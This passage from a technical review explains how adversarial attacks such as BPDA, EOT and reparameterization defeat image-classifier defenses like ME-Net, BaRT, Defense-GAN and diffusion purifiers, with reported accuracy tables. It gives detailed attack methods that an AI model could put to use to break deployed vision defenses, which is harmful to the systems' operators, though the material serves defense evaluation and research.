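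Either way, the method replaces the gradient of the loss with an estimated gradient of a smoother version of the loss, so no single layer needs a substitute. However, this takes a lot of computation, since 100 steps with 20,000 perturbations each require two million evaluations per image. The researchers leave open whether a smooth approximation of the k-winners-take-all function would make ordinary BPDA work.

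### ME-Net and the wrong suspect

The ME-Net defense, mentioned earlier, drops random pixels and fills them in again. It treats the image as a table of numbers. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues studied most, it fills the gaps by splitting the table into a sum of simple patterns and keeping only the strongest. ME-Net's designers attacked it with BPDA, replacing the entire procedure with the identity function on the backward pass.

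That choice looked suspicious because dropping pixels has an exact gradient. The attack also used only one random mask per step, which was a second flaw. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the designers' attack at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and then corrected the two flaws in turn.

| Attack on ME-Net | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Identity for the whole procedure, one mask per step | 35% | 50% |
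| Identity for the whole procedure, 40 masks per step | 15% | 32% |
| Identity for the filling-in only | slightly above 15% | not reported |

Averaging over masks improved the attack. Using exact gradients for the dropped pixels made it slightly worse, which the researchers did not expect. They also found that the defense barely reconstructed the dropped pixels on CIFAR-10 images, so the classifier received roughly the masked image, which is not close to the original. The identity therefore approximated the defense's output poorly, but it still gave a better attack than the exact gradients.

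One possible reason is sampling noise. With exact slopes, a pixel gets no information from the runs that dropped it, so its average depends on fewer than 40 runs. The identity uses the classifier's slope at the missing pixel in those dropped runs, which may be a reasonable guess at what the slope would have been if the pixel had been kept.

A better substitute would probably not have lowered accuracy much below 15%. When the researchers removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone, they could not push its accuracy below 10%, because training on masked and refilled images had made it somewhat robust. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net kept 32% accuracy, less than the 40% or more that adversarial training provides without ME-Net.

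### Compressors that invent detail

The identity worked better against ME-Net than its accuracy as an imitation suggested. Räber and colleagues found the reverse in August 2025, in a study of defenses that compress and rebuild images. They placed several compressors in front of standard ImageNet classifiers and attacked each combination using exact gradients, the identity, and a U-Net trained to imitate the compressor. They trained each U-Net for 20 passes over the data, adding noise to some images to include inputs resembling adversarial ones. They didn't need EOT because the compressors are deterministic.

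Some compressors, including Hyperprior, minimize distortion, the difference between each rebuilt image and its original. Others also aim for realism, which means the rebuilt images as a group should look like natural photographs. A realistic compressor may discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and generate a plausible one instead. HiFiC is a realistic compressor related to Hyperprior, and CRDR has a setting that controls the amount of realism.

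The table gives accuracy for the classifier ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255. For JPEG, the "exact" gradients come from a smooth relaxation.

| Compressor | No attack | Exact gradients | Identity | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

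Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. Attacks with its exact gradients had no effect, even after 400 steps, and replacing those gradients with random numbers made almost no difference. Attacks with either substitute succeeded. For HiFiC and CRDR, exact gradients worked best and the identity substitute worst. This is plausible for a compressor that generates texture, because a small change to the input can alter the generated detail in ways that neither substitute captures.

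The comparison is uneven, though, because the U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the others for 10. At ε = 16/255, the U-Net attack left 8.0% accuracy on the realistic CRDR, while ten steps with exact gradients left 13.9%. Räber and colleagues took this as a sign that exact gradients lose some of their value at large budgets. But in their separate test on 5,000 images, 100 steps with exact gradients left 2.5% accuracy. With equal numbers of steps, exact gradients beat the U-Net at all three budgets tested.

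The realistic setting also looks less robust when the attack runs for more steps. At ε = 4/255, its accuracy fell from 36.1% with 10 exact steps to 19.2% with 400, compared with 7.7% for the low-realism setting. Part of the remaining gap exists because the realistic setting is more accurate without an attack, but it also kept a larger share of its original accuracy (31%, compared with 17%).

The researchers give two explanations for the advantage of realism. A realistic output stays within the range of images the classifier was trained on, whereas compression artifacts can cause errors even without an attack. The invented detail may also cover up the perturbation. They argue that gradient masking is not responsible, because the loss surfaces were about equally rough at both settings. That similarity shows that realism doesn't add masking, but both surfaces were about six times as rough as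 the classifier's own, so both settings may involve some masking.

In the same study, ten-step attacks at ε = 8/255 on CRDR's most realistic setting left 24.3% accuracy when they used that setting's own gradients and 21.2% when they used gradients from a less realistic setting. When a substitute gradient produces a stronger attack than the exact one, the defense is usually masking its gradients. Accuracy also fell for all 11 already robust classifiers when the researchers put CRDR in front of them. The study therefore supports the claim that realistic compressors are partially robust, though stronger attacks may still reduce the measured robustness.

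In an extreme case from the same study, a substitute gradient produced a stronger attack than the defense's own gradient. The defense applied JPEG 50 times in a row, and the attacks used ε = 8/255. Differentiating through all 50 rounds left 67.9% accuracy, while using the gradient of a single round left 7.1%. An ordinary one-round JPEG defense kept 5.5%, so the other 49 rounds had mostly hidden the gradient.

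### How to check a substitute

When exact gradients are available, the simplest check is to run the attack once with them and once with the substitute. *DRIFT* proposes a defense that passes the image through one of several small learned filters. Each filter's output stays close to its input, but training pushes the filters' slopes apart, much as in the sine example. At ε = 4/255, PGD with EOT reduced one classifier's accuracy to 60.2% when it used the identity as the substitute, and to 53.8% when it used exact gradients. Exact gradients also lowered accuracy further on the other three classifiers, by 3 to 9 percentage points. *DRIFT* cites the 60.2% as evidence of robustness, but 53.8% is the better estimate.

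Finite differences offer a check that works without exact gradients. The tester picks a direction v of length 1 and a step size η, and compares the slope that the substitute predicts along v with

( L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ) / 2η.

If the defense is random, both losses should use the same random numbers, so that their difference reflects the change in the image.

*DRIFT* applied this check to its BPDA gradients in 2025, using ten random directions per image and step sizes of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, and the paper concludes that the gradients are informative. But the mismatch is small mainly because the directions were random. The median gradient length was 1.67, and a 224×224 image with three color channels has 150,528 values, so the slope along a random direction is typically only about 0.003. The reported mismatch is larger than that slope.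 If the true gradient has a similar length, a substitute gradient of zero would have passed the test just as well.

Testing along the attack direction reveals far more. In the mirror example, the substitute gradient (3, 0, 0, −1) predicts a slope of about 3.2 along its own direction. The finite-difference slope is −1.9, so one pair of loss values is enough to detect the error. The step size should also match the distance the attack covers. For the sine function, a step of 0.0001 gives slopes between about −9 and 11, depending on the starting point, while a step of 0.03 gives slopes between about 0.7 and 1.3.

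Gradient-free attacks are a further check because they use only the model's scores or labels. If one of them finds more adversarial examples than BPDA within the same budget, the substitute gradient is pointing the wrong way or BPDA is failing for some other reason. Tramèr and colleagues note that even attacks that see only the final label can match gradient attacks if they run until they converge. They consider attacks transferred from another model a poor replacement. The best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. The original evaluation of k-winners-take-all relied on transferred attacks and omitted the stronger attacks that use the defended model's scores or labels.

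A gradient-free attack must also query the defended model. *DRIFT* reports 81.0% accuracy on one classifier under Square, an attack that uses only scores, but the attacker was unaware of the defense. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the defense's gradients are usable.

Randomized defenses limit this check. Suppose a small change to the image raises the loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the attacker needs around 20,000 pairs of runs just to bring the error in the average difference down to 0.001. Someone testing their own defense can avoid many of these runs by reusing the random numbers within each pair, but an outside attacker can't. ME-Net withstood two gradient-free attacks in its designers' tests, but Tramèr and colleagues gave that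 result little weight because both attacks do badly against randomness.

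## Does adding more randomness defeat averaging?

Randomness increases the computation that gradient-free attacks need, and some defenders hoped that enough of it would defeat EOT as well. The best-known attempt, the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), combined many weak defenses into one, on the theory that an attacker who can beat each of them separately may not be able to beat them all at once (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019, *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*).

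### A barrage of 25 transformations

BaRT has a pool of 25 image transformations, which *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) sorts into ten groups, including JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming and changes of color. For each image, the defense picks up to ten transformations and applies them in a random order, each with a random strength. Ten transformations can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, not counting the different strengths.

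The designers of BaRT tested it against both BPDA and EOT. NVIDIA's blog post *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports that they could defeat each transformation 100% of the time when it was used alone. To attack the combination, they trained small networks to imitate the transformations and substituted these networks on the backward pass. On ImageNet, BaRT kept 16% accuracy under attack with five transformations per image and 36% with ten. With ten, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label never succeeded. The defense also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 65%.

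The designers described this as a 24-fold improvement, dividing 36% by the 1.5% that an adversarially trained network kept. The ratio is large mainly because that network did so badly. Still, 36% under both tools would have been a strong result if the attack had been as strong as it looked.

### Substitutes that imitate badly

Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT in 2022, with advice from its designers, who could not release their code. They attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at ε = 16/255, with 40 steps and ten transformations per run. All the attacks used EOT and differed only in how they computed gradients on the backward pass.

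| Pool of transformations | No attack | Trained substitutes | Identity | Exact slopes where available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of BaRT's | 88.1% | 52.3% | 36.5% | 25.2% |
| Differentiable ones only | 87.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 26.1% |

The trained substitutes took the most work and gave the weakest attack. The attack in the first row used exact slopes, with trained substitutes only for the few transformations that have no useful slope. It left about the same accuracy as the attack in the second row, which used exact slopes alone, so the non-differentiable transformations added almost no protection.

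Sitawarin and colleagues offer several explanations for why the trained substitutes failed. One is that each substitute has six layers that combine only neighboring pixels, so an output pixel can depend only on input pixels within about 11 positions of it. When a transformation cuts out the central 180×180 square of a 224×224 image and enlarges it to full size, the pixels at the corners of the square move 22 positions both horizontally and vertically, which is farther than the substitute can move them.

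All the substitutes nevertheless reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel. That still allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which is more than the attack's budget of 0.063.

The substitutes were also trained on untransformed images, but during an attack most of them receive images that earlier transformations have changed. Finally, errors compound along the chain. If each of ten substitutes produced a gradient that had a 0.9 correlation with the correct one, and their errors were independent, the correlation after all ten would be about 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35.

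*DRIFT* reports more recent results for BaRT with five transformations per image. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, a 40-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to between 5% and 11%, depending on the classifier. The attack used the identity as the backward-pass substitute and five draws per step. These implementations of BaRT may differ from the original, since their accuracy without an attack ranged from 51% to 74%.

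### Reducing the noise in the gradient

Sitawarin and colleagues then set aside non-differentiable steps to study randomness alone. They first built the strongest differentiable defense they could, using an automated search that repeatedly trained a version, attacked it and adjusted the transformations. The final Imagenette version applies up to 14 transformations per run from a pool of 18 and averages the classifier's probabilities over 20 runs.

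Attacking such a defense resembles training a network by stochastic gradient descent, where every step follows a noisy estimate of the gradient. Let σ² be an upper limit on the average squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient. If the loss is smooth and has a single peak, then with a suitable step size the remaining error after T steps is at most proportional to

1/T + σ/√T.

Reducing the error to a tenth takes ten times as many steps without noise, but a hundred times as many once the noise term dominates. The formula is only a guide, because a real classifier's loss has many peaks, but attacks with less variable gradients were indeed stronger in the researchers' experiments.

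Their first change was to the loss. Standard EOT raises the average of the losses,

(1/n) · Σ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y),

while the new attack raises the loss of the averaged logits,

L( (1/n) · Σ f(tᵢ(x)), y ),

where f now returns logits, the network's scores before it converts them into probabilities. For L, the attack uses the linear loss, which is the highest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the correct one.

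Cross-entropy gives the draws very unequal weights, while the linear loss weights them all equally. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the correct label's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. A draw with p = 0.1 therefore counts 90 times as much as a draw with p = 0.99, and one or two unusual draws can dominate an average of ten.

The second change deliberately distorts the gradient. The classifier is a residual network, in which each block adds the result of a computation to its input. The slope of a block is therefore 1, from the connection that skips the computation, plus the slope of the computation. The attack halves the computation's slope on the backward pass. Other researchers had invented this technique to help adversarial examples transfer between models. It suits a random defense because each draw acts like a separate model, which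 is also how Liu and Wei later described EOT. As with BPDA, the attacker uses an incorrect gradient because it is more useful than the correct one.

The third change was aggregated momentum. With ordinary momentum, the attack keeps a running total of past gradients, multiplies it by a constant such as 0.9 at each step, and moves along the total. This averages over roughly the last ten steps without computing extra gradients, but the best constant varies by defense. Aggregated momentum keeps several totals with different constants and moves along their average, so the attacker doesn't need to find the best one.

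Within each step, the new attack also uses the same transformations in the same order for all n draws and varies only the other random choices, such as the transformations' strengths. This biases the estimate but makes it less variable, and it lets a graphics processor compute the draws together.

### What the new attack achieved

The tuned defense looked robust under standard EOT on Imagenette and had almost no robustness under the new attack.

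| Attack | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

The gap on CIFAR-10 is only four points. Sitawarin and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they note that some transformations work poorly on small images. For CIFAR-10, the search may therefore have selected milder ones whose gradients vary less.

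They also tested parts of the attack separately on Imagenette.

| Version of the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 70.8% |
| Standard EOT with a fixed order within each step | 51.4% |
| Linear loss and skip-connection gradients, without momentum | 51% |
| Aggregated momentum, without the new loss | 23% |
| All changes together | 6.3% |

Every version except the first used the fixed order. The paper credits the loss, the skip-connection gradients and the momentum, but fixing the order by itself brought accuracy under standard EOT to 51.4%. Adding the linear loss and skip-connection gradients without momentum left accuracy about the same. If those two versions ran for the same number of steps, the new loss and gradients helped only when combined with momentum.

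Using more draws per step didn't make standard EOT more effective. With 200 steps, accuracy under attack was 74.8% at five draws per step, 74.5% at ten and 76.1% at twenty. A tester who increased the number of draws until accuracy stopped falling would have stopped immediately and concluded that the defense was about 75% robust. Adding steps helped more than adding draws, at least with the linear loss and skip-connection gradients. At ten draws per step, going from 50 to 800 steps lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 51.7%. At 200 steps, going from five to twenty draws lowered it only from 66.9% to 59.6%.

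Combining transformations mostly slowed the attack down. When the defense used only one group of transformations, such as blurs or geometric changes, a 200-step attack reduced accuracy to 8.4% or less. A similar 200-step attack left the full defense with about 60% accuracy, but the complete attack eventually reduced it to 6.3%.

### Why AutoAttack failed

AutoAttack did worse than standard EOT on both datasets, even though it is a standard test of robustness and used ten draws per step. One reason is that its component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, and a random classifier may classify the same image correctly on the next run.

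Sitawarin and colleagues also tried counting an image as a failure if the defense misclassified it even once during the attack. Accuracy was still 77.3% under this rule, which favors the attacker. AutoAttack has a separate mode for random models, which runs two attacks with 20 draws per step. Accuracy on new runs was 88.6% after this attack, compared with 89.0% without any attack. A high score under AutoAttack is therefore very weak evidence that a defense with this much randomness is robust.

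The defense also did worse than adversarial training, which kept 37.1% accuracy on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10 without any randomness. When the researchers combined the two, accuracy rose to only 8.7% on Imagenette and 41.3% on CIFAR-10. The new attack needs more than a thousand steps to reach full strength, but the researchers could run only 50 steps per training example. The combined defense therefore trained against a weak attack, as the thermometer-encoded network had.

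### Defenses with too little randomness

Most random defenses are much less random than this one. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked whether attackers had needed EOT to break these defenses. They first tested a defense that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. With 50 gradients per image at ε = 8/255, PGD succeeded on every image, whether it took 10 steps with five draws each or 50 steps with one draw each.

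They then took the published attacks on five randomized defenses, reduced the number of draws to one, and adjusted the number and size of the steps. Three of the defenses were in the 2018 case study. The larger gradient counts below come from the original attacks, which may have used more gradients than they needed.

| Defense | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients with one draw per step | Success |
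|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

Attacks with one random draw per step succeeded on 98.4% and 96.1% of images against the other two defenses. The result for stochastic activation pruning probably applies only to the weakened 2018 copy, because Dhillon and Carlini found that the original EOT attack failed against the correct version.

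Gao and colleagues explain that an iterative attack already averages over its steps. If the steps are small, the image hardly changes from one to the next, so 50 steps with one draw each have nearly the same effect as a few steps with many draws. In the convergence formula, averaging n draws per step divides σ by √n, so the noise term becomes σ/√(nT). This term depends only on the total number of gradients, nT, while the other term, 1/T, shrinks with more steps. According to the formula, an attack with a fixed number of gradients therefore converges best with one draw per step.

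However, the formula applies to steps proportional to the gradient, while PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the gradient's signs. In the earlier example with slopes of +3 and −1, steps based on single draws canceled out no matter how many the attack took. One draw per step works when most draws agree on the sign, which seems to have been true of these defenses.

EOT did help when Gao and colleagues added heavy random noise to ImageNet images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Targeted PGD succeeded on 34.8% of images with 1,000 steps using one noise draw each, and on 40.3% with 100 steps using ten draws each. At half that noise level, plain PGD did well if it ran for more steps. Testers should therefore try both more steps and more draws per step, keeping the total number of gradients the same.

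### Robustness that comes from mistakes

A defender could make the transformations more random, but the classifier must still recognize the transformed images. Designers usually train it on these images, which makes it more invariant, meaning its answer depends less on the transformation. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. If the classifier gave the same answer under every transformation, attacking the defended classifier would be the same as attacking the undefended one.

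They illustrate the argument with a classifier that receives a single number x. x follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean equal to the label, which is +1 or −1. The best undefended classifier outputs the sign of x. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ², and the attacker can move x by up to ε. The table applies their formulas with σ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
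|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defended, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defended and retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Defended and retrained, majority of many runs | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column. By that measure, the defense helps at first, but the benefit disappears as retraining and voting restore ordinary accuracy. Accuracy under attack, in the third column, never rises above that of the undefended classifier. In this example, the defense looks more robust only because it misclassifies some vulnerable inputs before the attack begins, which excludes them from the count.

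The same trade-off appeared on Imagenette with BaRT, using up to six transformations. Training the classifier on transformed images raised its accuracy on unattacked images above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With added noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a chosen label almost never succeeded before this training and succeeded much more often after it. Limiting BaRT to six transformations reduced computation but left out the settings that made Sitawarin and colleagues' defense so slow to attack.

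### When the exact average misleads

Randomness also has theoretical support. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in a game-theoretic model that some random classifier can outperform any deterministic one. They also built a classifier that picks one of two networks at random, which kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD adapted to the randomness, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

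With only two networks, the attacker can compute the average gradient exactly, without sampling noise. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that an attack that follows this exact average can still miss adversarial examples. Suppose the ℓ2 budget is 0.10, raising one pixel by 0.09 fools the first network, and raising another pixel by 0.09 fools the second. If both networks have equal slopes, PGD starting from the original image raises both pixels equally and reaches the budget at 0.071 each, which fools neither network. Using the whole budget on one pixel would fool the defense half the time.

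Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack instead goes through the networks one at a time. At each step, it computes a change that would fool the next network and keeps it if the average accuracy doesn't rise. On one CIFAR-10 defense of the kind Pinot and colleagues proposed, accuracy was 61.1% under PGD with the exact average gradient and 40.7% under the new attack. A single adversarially trained network kept 45.7% accuracy. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied how often the defense used each network, it always worked best using only the adversarially trained one. These results don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a better random classifier exists but not that this construction produces one.

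This weakness matters most for defenses that train their components to have dissimilar gradients, as *DRIFT* does with its four filters. Its designers argue that earlier random defenses failed because gradients from different draws pointed in similar directions, not because there was too little randomness. In their tests, training the filters this way raised accuracy under PGD with EOT from 3.7% to 53.8% on one network. But Dbouk and Shanbhag had warned that such training can exploit the flaw in averaging. For three networks trained to have different weaknesses, accuracy was 43.4% under the averaged attack but 14.9% under their own attack.

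The *DRIFT* evaluation did not include an attack of this kind. Its main results used only five random draws per step, although in its own tests more draws lowered accuracy further. Each run of the defense uses one of the four filters, so if that choice is the only randomness, an attacker can compute the exact average from four gradients.

### Does a costly attack count as protection?

Even if randomness can't stop an attacker, it might make attacks take too much computing time. NVIDIA reports that running all the attacks on BaRT took almost a year of computing time on one of its DGX servers, and compares this to cryptography, where breaking a code is possible in principle but would take too long in practice. Sitawarin and colleagues agree that randomness makes attacks far less efficient.

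But the year of computing was for a whole research evaluation. An attacker who wants to fool the classifier with one image might need 1,000 steps with ten draws each, or 10,000 gradients, which is feasible. The comparison with cryptography also fails as the defense grows. The work of guessing a secret key doubles with each extra bit. Adding a transformation multiplies the number of possible combinations, but, as with random resizing and padding, that number does not determine the attacker's work.

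Randomness can even help an attacker who can retry. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that if a random defense classifies an image correctly with probability p, it classifies the image correctly on all N attempts with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.9 and 22 attempts, that is about 10%. A deterministic defense gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

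Lucas and colleagues then made three random defenses deterministic by using the same random numbers for every prediction. Two were about as robust as before. The third, which uses a diffusion model, dropped from 88% accuracy to 67%, but alternating among only three fixed noise patterns brought it back to 88%. They conclude that most of the robustness came from other parts of these defenses and that designers should avoid randomness where they can, because it makes testing harder.

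The argument that averaging demands too much of the attacker is more convincing when the attacker can only query the model. Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations hinder an attacker who knows little about them and can make few queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes multiplying the model's scores by a random factor as a defense, tested several random defenses against the Square attack with EOT. Averaging ten queries at each of 1,000 steps takes 10,000 queries per image, which a service could notice or charge for. The attack still succeeded on almost 80% of images against one older random defense and 70% against two others. It succeeded less often against the new defense, particularly when the defense drew its factor from a wider range.

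Some designers still argue that randomness deters white-box attackers by making attacks require more computation. *MOAT* (2026) is a defense for vision transformers, a common type of image network, against inputs that make them do unnecessary computation. It resizes each image at random and rounds values, and the paper argues that an attacker would need EOT, which would take much more computation. Yet Gao and colleagues defeated random resizing and padding with 200 gradients and no EOT. Their attack aimed to cause wrong labels rather than extra computation, so *MOAT* needs its own test, but the need for EOT is weak evidence of protection.

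*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) instead proposes a defense that alters the model's scores deterministically. The altered scores steer a querying attacker in the wrong direction, and averaging over more queries doesn't remove the error. A white-box attacker can avoid the problem by computing gradients from the original scores.

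## How well do the tools work against defenses that rebuild the image?

Purification defenses are harder to attack with BPDA and EOT than most other defenses. A purifier runs a generative model, often many times in a row and with random choices, and its output can differ noticeably from its input. The 2018 case study included two purifiers, and BPDA worked much better against one than the other.

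### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend's designers argued that adversarial examples mostly lie where natural images are rare. Their defense uses PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable each pixel value is given the pixels before it. It goes through the pixels in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a small distance of the original. The designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with an ordinarily trained classifier. They dismissed attacks that backpropagate through the defense, arguing that the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation.

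BPDA avoids both problems because it skips the purifier on the backward pass. The identity function is a natural substitute there, since PixelDefend limits how far each pixel value can move, which keeps its output close to its input. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 9%. They also found that PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier.

Defense-GAN has no such limit. It uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image, here of a handwritten digit. Given an input x, the defense searches for the z whose image is closest to x, using gradient descent from several random starting points. It then classifies G(z) instead of x. The designers attacked their defense by differentiating through the whole search. Even with perturbations of any size allowed, this attack fooled their weakest model only 30% of the time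 and their strongest less than 5%. Such a low success rate for an unlimited attack is a warning sign of gradient masking.

The third technique from 2018, reparameterization, removes the search from the calculation. The attacker writes the adversarial image as x′ = h(z), where h is a differentiable function chosen so that the purifier g leaves its outputs alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

The attacker can then differentiate f(h(z)), where f is the classifier, and ignore g. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself, because an ideal search would find that the closest generated image to G(z) is G(z). The attack starts from the generated image closest to x and minimizes

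‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong and c sets its weight. Each gradient passes through the generator only once, so it doesn't vanish or explode.

This attack found an adversarial example every time. The changes averaged about 2.1 in length, compared with 1.45 for a classifier without the defense. The generator can therefore produce digits that look like the original and still fool the classifier, and even a perfect Defense-GAN would only force the attacker to make somewhat larger changes.

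The same images fail against the real Defense-GAN because its search is imperfect. Suppose each image the generator can make corresponds to a single number z, the classifier is wrong when z is above 0.60, and the attacker submits the image at 0.62. The search starts at 0.20, and each of its ten steps removes 20% of the remaining distance. It stops at 0.62 − 0.42 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.575, which is below 0.60, so the classifier labels the rebuilt image correctly.

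An attacker who runs the real search on the forward pass can see this and aim higher. In the example, the image at 0.65 ends up just above 0.60. BPDA works this way, but it succeeded against Defense-GAN only 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy. The real search has many dimensions and random starting points, so its errors are much harder to predict than those in the example.

Those successes also required large changes. Athalye and colleagues report the largest change as 0.0051 "normalized". They equate 0.0019 on the same scale with a length of 1.45, so the scale must be the length divided by the 784 pixels. The largest change then has a length of about 4, or a root-mean-square change of about 0.14, which is easy to see in the image. Still, the 55% is little evidence for the idea behind Defense-GAN, because the protection came from errors in the search, and a better search would have removed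 it.

### How a diffusion purifier works

Most recent purifiers use diffusion models. DiffPure, the best known, adds random noise to the input and then removes it in many small steps. The noisy image is

√α · x + √(1 − α) · n

where n is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as the defense adds more noise. At each denoising step, a network estimates the noise in the current image, and the defense subtracts a little of it and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure takes 100 such steps. Too little noise would leave the perturbation in place, while too much would erase the object in the picture.

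The designers hoped the noise would drown out the perturbation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) describes a noise schedule in which α is about 0.90 after 100 steps. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32 on the scale from −1 to 1 that these models use. A budget of 8/255 is 0.063 on that scale, so the noise in each pixel value is about five times as large as the perturbation.

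But the attacker coordinates the changes to all 3,072 values. After the scaling by √α, the perturbation can have a length of about 3.3, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise hides the perturbation in any single pixel, but a network that combines thousands of values can still detect it. Whether the perturbation survives therefore depends mainly on how the denoising network processes it.

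### Why evaluators relied on BPDA

Backpropagation needs every layer's intermediate values, and 100 evaluations of a large network produce more of them than a graphics processor can hold. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists this memory use as one reason earlier attacks failed against diffusion purifiers, along with randomness and vanishing or exploding gradients. BPDA with the identity avoids the memory and gradient problems, and EOT handles the randomness. According to Lee and Kim, most designers of these defenses therefore treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack available. Liu and Wei note that BPDA assumes purification brings adversarial images close to clean ones.

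The DiffPure paper tries to do better with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process and solves a second differential equation backward to get the gradient, without storing the intermediate values. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim instead shortened the process. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, for example 10 instead of 100, and ordinary backpropagation through 10 steps fits in memory. The attacker uses the short version for both the forward and backward passes, then tests the finished image on the full defense. Athalye and colleagues had found that using the identity function in both passes failed completely against PixelDefend, but the shortened process approximates the full one much more closely.

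The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. ADP is an earlier purifier similar to a diffusion model. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that steers each denoising step toward the original input to preserve its content. DISCO doesn't use diffusion, and its result comes from backpropagating through the defense itself.

| Defense | BPDA | Gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
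| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

BPDA overestimated the accuracy of all four defenses by 33 to 52 percentage points. The adjoint method was only slightly better than BPDA against DiffPure, leaving its accuracy at 74.4%. When attacked with adjoint gradients, SODEF, another defense that Lee and Kim tested, appeared to raise its classifier's robust accuracy from 53.7% to 57.8%. Ordinary backpropagation lowered that figure to 49.3%, which showed that SODEF had made the classifier less robust.

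Later work supports the result for DiffPure. *ADBM* (2024) used gradients through the full process with many random draws, and this attack left DiffPure with 45.8% accuracy at 100 denoising steps. The shortened process gave a result within about one percentage point of that, so the shortcut probably did not weaken Lee and Kim's attack much. The choice of attack mattered more, since DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 46.8% under PGD with EOT.

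### Where the identity goes wrong

In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* offered an explanation for BPDA's weakness against these purifiers. Blurring and JPEG compression leave an image largely intact, so the identity approximates them reasonably well, but diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to unattacked images.

The study computed each attack on a fast purifier with three denoising steps, then tested the resulting images on other defenses at ε = 4/255. BPDA with EOT fooled a classifier behind a simple averaging filter 77.6% of the time but succeeded against DiffPure only 15.8% of the time. Using gradients through the fast purifier instead raised the success rate against DiffPure to 63.6%. Because these attacks were transferred, their success rates also depend on how closely the fast purifier resembles each target.

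A defense's distance from the identity function is probably only part of the explanation. BPDA succeeded on 64.0% of images against the diffusion purifier that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2025, compared with 54.2% against JPEG. The identity approximation also worked well against ME-Net, whose output differs considerably from its input.

The attack depends on which changes survive the purifier. A denoiser tends to remove fine speckle and preserve broad changes in shading. The identity approximation passes the classifier's gradient back to the input unchanged, so the gradient doesn't reflect which changes the purifier will erase. Gradients computed through the purifier include this information, which is likely why they work much better.

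### Conflicting gradients and repeated attempts

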